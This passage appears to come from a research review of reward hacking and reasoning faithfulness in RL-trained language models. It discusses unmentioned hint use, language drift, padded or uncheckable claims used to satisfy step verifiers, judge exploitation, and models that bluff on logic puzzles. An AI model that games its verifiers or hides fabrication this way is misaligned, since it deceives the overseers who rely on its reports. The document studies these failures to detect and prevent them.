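Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The rate at which models mentioned the hint when they had used it was often below 20 percent. Outcome-based reinforcement learning raised this rate at first, but the improvement stalled as training continued.

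In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) followed two models through 800 steps of outcome-based training. A separate model read the reasoning and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score is the share of influenced answers that this judge detected, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it judged to be uninfluenced.

During training on math problems, the average score rose by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell 0.04 below that peak. On a mix of math, code, science and instruction-following tasks, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09, so the improvement doesn't always stall. The early figures use the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, which exaggerates the early gain and makes later progress look smaller.

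A higher score may not mean that the model relies more on its reasoning. When producing the answer, models with higher scores tended to place less attention on the reasoning and more on the prompt, which contained the hint. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it produces a new one, and it is only indirect evidence of cause. Xiong and colleagues also changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and measured whether the answer changed to match. For one of the two models, the results agreed closely with the hint scores on most tasks.

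Yu, Chen and colleagues ran a hint test on their Gemma models too. They used only hints that pointed to wrong answers, on questions the model had answered correctly without a hint.

| Training | Mentioned the hint, judged by a model (%) | Named the hint or its source explicitly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Outcome only | 18.8 | 13.3 |
| Outcome and CIR | 10.7 | 7.2 |
| Outcome and CRoS | 34.0 | 26.0 |

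The outcome reward changed the rate of mentions little, and whether the rate rose or fell depends on how strictly a mention is defined. The CIR reward lowered the rate under both definitions, perhaps because very short reasoning leaves little room to mention anything.

CRoS raised the rate considerably, but it also made the model more likely to follow the hints. The sycophancy score, averaged over the same four types of hint, was 0.139 with the outcome reward and 0.218 with CRoS. If this score is the share of questions on which the model followed the hint, it did so without saying so on roughly 11 percent of questions with the outcome reward and 14 percent with CRoS. The CRoS model was also less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that depends more on its reasoning is more likely to carry over a bad answer from it.

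### When reasoning departs from ordinary language

A model can also depend on reasoning that people find hard to follow. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define *language drift* as the distance between what people would write and what the model writes:

$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

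Here $x$ is a prompt, $\pi$ is the model, and each distribution covers the reasoning and the answer together. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions match and infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something that people sometimes write.

Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised fine-tuning puts an upper limit on drift but RLVR doesn't. The proof treats RLVR as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. One such sequence gives more and more probability to the least human-like reasoning followed by the right answer, which an outcome reward doesn't penalize. But real training starts from the model's own samples and often penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy. The proof includes neither, so it shows that drift is possible, not that it is likely, as they acknowledge. It also shows only that the limit for supervised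 fine-tuning is finite, so that limit could be extremely large.

According to another theorem, any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing some performance. But they also count changes in the answer as drift. Suppose that after a given piece of reasoning, people answer "the Vistula" 90 percent of the time and "the Seine" 10 percent. A model that writes the same reasoning but answers "the Vistula" 99 percent of the time has a drift of 0.14. At 99.9999 percent, its drift is 1.06, and at 100 percent it is infinite. The theorem would therefore hold even if the reasoning stayed in ordinary English.

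Sullivan and Koller respond that if the same reasoning leads to different answers, its meaning has changed. That may be true when people's usual reasoning on a problem is wrong. In the Curie example, the model has only stopped making a mistake.

Their experiments test more directly how readable the reasoning is. They trained three small base models on grade-school math, either with RLVR or by fine-tuning on worked solutions. Three other models then read part of each chain of reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it led to.

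For Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, the readers did worse on reasoning from the RLVR models, even when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, there was almost no difference. Qwen could solve many of the problems before training, so Sullivan and Koller concluded that drift arises when a task requires new behavior. The study covered only three models and one set of problems, so other differences between the models could also explain the result.

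Reasoning that is harder to read may also just contain more mistakes. In one problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The RLVR-trained Llama model wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and gave the correct answer, 23. This could be a new way of writing subtraction or an ordinary error, but a step verifier that checks the equation literally would reject it.

The unusual text still affected the answers. When the researchers replaced a reasoning chain with one of similar length from another problem, the RLVR-trained Llama models became much less likely to give their original answer, so the length of the text alone was not enough to produce that answer.

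The drift also differed between runs. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR from the same starting point on the same problems were worse at following one another's reasoning than models trained on worked solutions were. A second copy of a model trained the same way may therefore be poor at checking the first one's reasoning.

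## Do step rewards remove fabrication or teach the model to hide it?

Step rewards can remove fabrication or teach the model to hide it, depending on what the verifier misses. Nie and colleagues' models wrote fewer unsupported sentences after training, even according to a judge not used in training. Other models learned to satisfy a weak verifier while their reasoning got worse. None of the main methods has been through every test that could settle the question.

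Hiding doesn't require any intention, because a model may simply come to write more of the false steps that its verifier misses.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model writes 100 sentences, of which 20 are false, and the training verifier catches 16 of them. After training, the verifier catches only 4 in another 100 sentences. The model may be fabricating less, or it may have switched to fabrications that the verifier misses.

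| | False sentences | Training verifier catches | Second verifier catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| After training, fabrication removed | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| After training, fabrication hidden | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The training verifier gives the same results whether the model has stopped fabricating or learned to hide it. A second verifier can distinguish these cases only if it misses different errors than the first. The table assumes the second verifier catches 80 percent of false sentences of every kind.

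Human annotators can also compare the reasoning with the passages. New questions can target facts the model misread earlier, which it should get wrong if it still misreads them. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity may distinguish true claims from false ones even when the difference doesn't show in the model's text. The gains should persist across all of these tests if training removed the fabrication, but shrink if training hid it.

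A model can also produce fewer false sentences by writing less, as Gui and colleagues' model did in mathematics, or lower their proportion by adding true but useless ones. A good test has to rule out both. Even a step that passes every test could have no causal importance.

### Nie and colleagues' tests

Nie and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model reason about news articles. Before training, only 6 percent of its reasoning chains were fully supported. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figure was 28.4 percent, although 92.0 percent of its answers were supported. During GRPO training, the smaller model's answers became better supported, but its share of fully supported chains fell. Both rose when the researchers used their own method.

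An outcome reward that improves answers at the expense of reasoning would produce this pattern, but so could longer chains, because a chain counts as fully supported only if every sentence passes. If each sentence had an independent 21 percent chance of being unsupported, about 6 percent of 12-sentence chains would pass, but only 0.35 percent of 24-sentence chains. Nie and colleagues don't report a per-sentence rate for the GRPO model, so it may have fabricated more often or just written more. With Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO lowered the share of supported answers on the same news questions from 92.0 to 81.7 percent.

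For their own method, they do report the share of unsupported sentences, both among all sentences and among the key sentences alone. To find the key sentences, they removed sentences one at a time to see which removal made the answer least predictable to the model. They then looked for the earlier sentence that mattered most to that one, and repeated this step until they reached the article.

| Model | Answer | Unsupported, all sentences (%) | Unsupported, key sentences (%) |
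|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Right | 21.0 → 7.5 | 19.3 → 5.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Wrong | 40.6 → 13.9 | 35.8 → 10.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Right | 8.3 → 5.4 | 7.0 → 4.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Wrong | 19.7 → 11.5 | 18.8 → 9.8 |

Padding could lower the first set of rates but should have little effect on the second, because useless sentences are unlikely to be key ones. Both sets fell by similar proportions, so padding doesn't explain the gain. The rates also fell in responses with wrong answers, where supported and unsupported sentences earn the same reward.

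HHEM-2.1 supplied the verdicts during training, while the judge was Qwen3-32B, so the improvement held with a different verifier. But the two models do a similar job and may miss some of the same errors. Tu and colleagues warn that small changes in setup can change a judge's scores by as much as the gains papers report. They recommend rewording the judge's prompt, testing it on adversarial responses and reporting how often different judges agree. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may be biased and call for more human evaluation. They used their human labels only to measure the accuracy of HHEM-2.1, not the change in the model's reasoning.

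### Questions built from the mistakes

Nie and colleagues' other test used the questions mentioned earlier, which GPT-5.2 wrote to provoke the mistakes in a model's unsupported reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had made mistakes on 59.5 percent of its set, and Qwen3-1.7B on 48.8 percent. They then gave such questions to the trained models. The table shows the percentage of supported answers.

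| Model | Untrained | GRPO | FSPO | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.5 | 52.9 | 44.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.3 | 62.2 | 54.3 | 68.1 |

The untrained models are at a disadvantage because the researchers picked the questions those models failed. A model with different weaknesses would tend to do better on these questions without being more reliable. For example, GRPO made Qwen3-1.7B about 10 points worse on ordinary news questions but about 10 points better on the selected ones.

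GRPO is a fairer comparison because the GRPO models weren't used to choose the questions. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Nie and colleagues' method beat GRPO by 6.5 points on ordinary news questions and by 12.6 on the new ones. They emphasize this result, but with Qwen3-1.7B the lead shrank by about half, from 11.5 points to 5.9. Even the best models gave unsupported answers to about a third of the questions.

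### Ways to satisfy a step verifier

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A model can do this by writing true but useless sentences or by repeating supported ones. Such repetition led Nie and colleagues to penalize near-copies.

A model can also make claims that the verifier can't check. FSPO penalizes "Curie grew up in Kraków" because Passage A contradicts it. But if the model invents "Curie spent her summers in Kraków," no passage supports or contradicts the claim, so the verdict is neutral. The sentence then gets the same advantage as the whole response, and if that advantage is positive, training makes the invention more likely. Li and Ng report that FSPO raised the average factuality score, but that average also rises when an uncheckable sentence replaces a contradicted one. Gui and colleagues' method would give the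 invented claim no credit in a successful response, and Nie and colleagues' method would penalize it.

Measuring how far a verifier's score has drifted from the truth is usually hard because nobody knows the true score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) introduces a task where the true score can be calculated. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A 4-billion-parameter model must explain each decision by citing the features responsible. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so an exact check can find every minimal set of features that determines a decision.

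The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a complete reason that the model cites). The researchers trained the model on this score, and then on flawed substitutes. One substitute, the sufficiency reward, depended only on whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so the model could always satisfy it by citing every feature.

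Suppose three features settle a decision and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. The sufficiency reward is 1, but precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the true score is 2 × 0.375/(0.375 + 1) ≈ 0.55.

The table shows the true score after training, on programs the model was not trained on. The model started at 0.731. Where there are two numbers, they come from separate runs.

| Training reward | True score | Average features cited |
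|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Right decision only | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

In the first sufficiency run, the explanations scored 0.940 under the flawed reward, while their true score fell to 0.667. They also got slightly shorter, so a length check would not have caught the padding.

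An imperfect verifier isn't always harmful, however. The language model judge did about as well as the exact check. Arunkumar and colleagues argue that a developer can often predict the damage before training by giving the verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and counting how often it prefers the worse one. A reward for the right decision alone did so 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, and the sufficiency reward did so 21 percent of the time. They summarize the loss in true score as

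$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

where $s$ is this error rate and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differ. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. Overrating does more damage because it gives the model something to exploit, while underrating mostly wastes good examples.

Those constants changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models. The sufficiency reward still did worse than the exact check in all ten repeat runs, but the gap was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. They tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it.

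The padded explanations also did well on a new test that used real access policies. The model trained on sufficiency got the highest combined score, 0.779, because citing nearly every feature gave it a recall of 0.965, even though its precision tied for the lowest. A gain on new questions is therefore weak evidence if the scoring still favors padding.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to such rewards. HHEM-2.1 has no equivalent, but Gui and colleagues' list of necessary facts serves a similar purpose.

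Checking the answer as well as the steps helps against some forms of reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a model trained only on scores from a process reward model. It wrote long, orderly solutions that scored highly but contained basic errors and reached wrong answers. The paper's method uses the step scores only when the answer check gives no signal, and the step and answer scores then rose together. This protects against wrong answers, so it would not help with the Kraków response, whose answer is correct.

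A stronger verifier also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two language models as judges of whole responses to medical questions. With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the policy's score on a separate medical test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the score kept improving until training ended.

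### Errors that people find harder to see

Human labels aren't a perfect test either, because some errors are hard for people to notice. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that answer questions about images. They had 65 volunteers judge whether statements matched images, with five people per item and a 20-second limit. Calling a cloudy sky "clear and cloudless" is an obvious error, while calling a boat "wooden" is an elusive one if the picture barely shows what the boat is made of.

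They trained three models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using a reward for correct answers. They then trained them again with DAPO-V, which adds a larger penalty for wrong answers to questions that people find difficult:

$$R=C-\frac{\lambda}{p}\,(1-a)(1-C)$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $a$ is the share of people who judged the item correctly, and $p$ is the share of training questions that have these human judgments. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the model makes too many hard-to-spot errors and lowers it when the model makes few. When $\lambda/p$ is 1, a wrong answer loses 0.2 points if 80 percent of people judged the item correctly and 0.8 points if only 20 percent did.

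For one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, ten people also examined 100 erroneous sentences from each version's image descriptions, without knowing which version had written them.

| Training | Accuracy, obvious (%) | Accuracy, elusive (%) | Errors people detected (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 32.7 | 70.0 | 12.4 |
| DAPO | 80.6 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 13.2 |
| DAPO-V | 82.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 | 11.8 |

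After ordinary training, the model made fewer errors on the questions, but people detected fewer of the errors in its descriptions. This could have happened without the model learning to hide errors. DAPO removed 58 percent of the wrong answers to the obvious questions but only 36 percent of those to the elusive ones, so a larger share of the remaining errors was hard to spot.

The number of errors people miss also depends on how many the descriptions contain. On a separate set of images, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object was 29.6 percent before training, 28.8 percent after DAPO and 28.2 percent after DAPO-V. If the detection rates applied there too, people would miss an error in about 9, 12 and 6 of every 100 descriptions, respectively. These are rough estimates because the detection study also covered other kinds of errors.

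With 100 sentences per version, the 10-point drop after DAPO could be chance, but the 17-point difference between DAPO and DAPO-V is less likely to be. In all three models, the defense also improved accuracy on elusive questions by 5.8 to 9.7 points over DAPO. Adding the same penalty to PPO and GRPO raised accuracy on these questions by 4.1 and 5.2 points. Pang and colleagues didn't reward individual reasoning steps, so their results don't show how FSPO or either FaithRL method would affect detection. Earlier research they cite found that penalizing visible bad reasoning can make it less visible.

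### What a probe can read after a model starts bluffing

The best evidence from inside the models comes from Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, although their reward didn't score reasoning steps either. Some of their models ended up calling nearly every goal derivable, because that claim earned a reward without a proof. Before training with this reward, the researchers had fitted a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and compares it with a cutoff. They then applied the unchanged probe to ten models that had collapsed in this way.

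The probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle. A random derivable puzzle scored higher than a random underivable one 92 to 99 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. But the scores had shifted, so at its original cutoff the probe mislabeled 55 to 98 percent of the underivable puzzles as derivable. Anyone using it as a lie detector would have needed a new cutoff. In the models that ended honest, the original cutoff still gave the right label 91 to 99.6 percent of the time.

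The collapsed models therefore still contained information about the right answer that no longer appeared in their outputs. This is knowledge only in a limited sense, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use when it answers.

It is also unclear what the probe measures. Before the training, the model answered about 99 percent of the underivable puzzles honestly, so its answers nearly always matched the truth. The probe may therefore have learned to measure how strongly the model leaned toward answering "derivable," rather than whether the puzzle was derivable. If so, training that pushed every answer toward "derivable" could raise all the scores and still leave a gap between the two kinds of puzzle.

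Bottman and Oblomkov call it "bluffing" when the model makes the unproved claim and the claim is false. The reward alone is enough to explain why the model made the claim, so the result doesn't show that it intended to deceive anyone. The experiment also covered only one 3-billion-parameter model and one kind of puzzle.

### Which tests the methods have passed

The table covers the three main methods that reward supported steps. "Not reported" means neither the method's developers nor the other teams discussed here published such a test.

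| Test | FSPO | Gui and colleagues' FaithRL | Nie and colleagues' FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judge of the reasoning | Not reported | Not reported | Passed |
| Human labels on the reasoning after training | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| New kinds of questions | Mixed, and below GRPO on questions built from mistakes | More right answers than GRPO in mathematics | Ahead of GRPO on questions built from mistakes |
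| Internal activity | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Gui and colleagues' mathematics results are good evidence that the answers improved, but they can't rule out hidden fabrication in the steps, because Gui and colleagues name no separate judge for the steps. Nie and colleagues' method has the best evidence of removing fabrication, though all of it comes from their own experiments on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

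The missing human test would cost only about $800. That would cover labels for 200 responses from before training and 200 from after, at the $2 per response that Nie and colleagues paid annotators.
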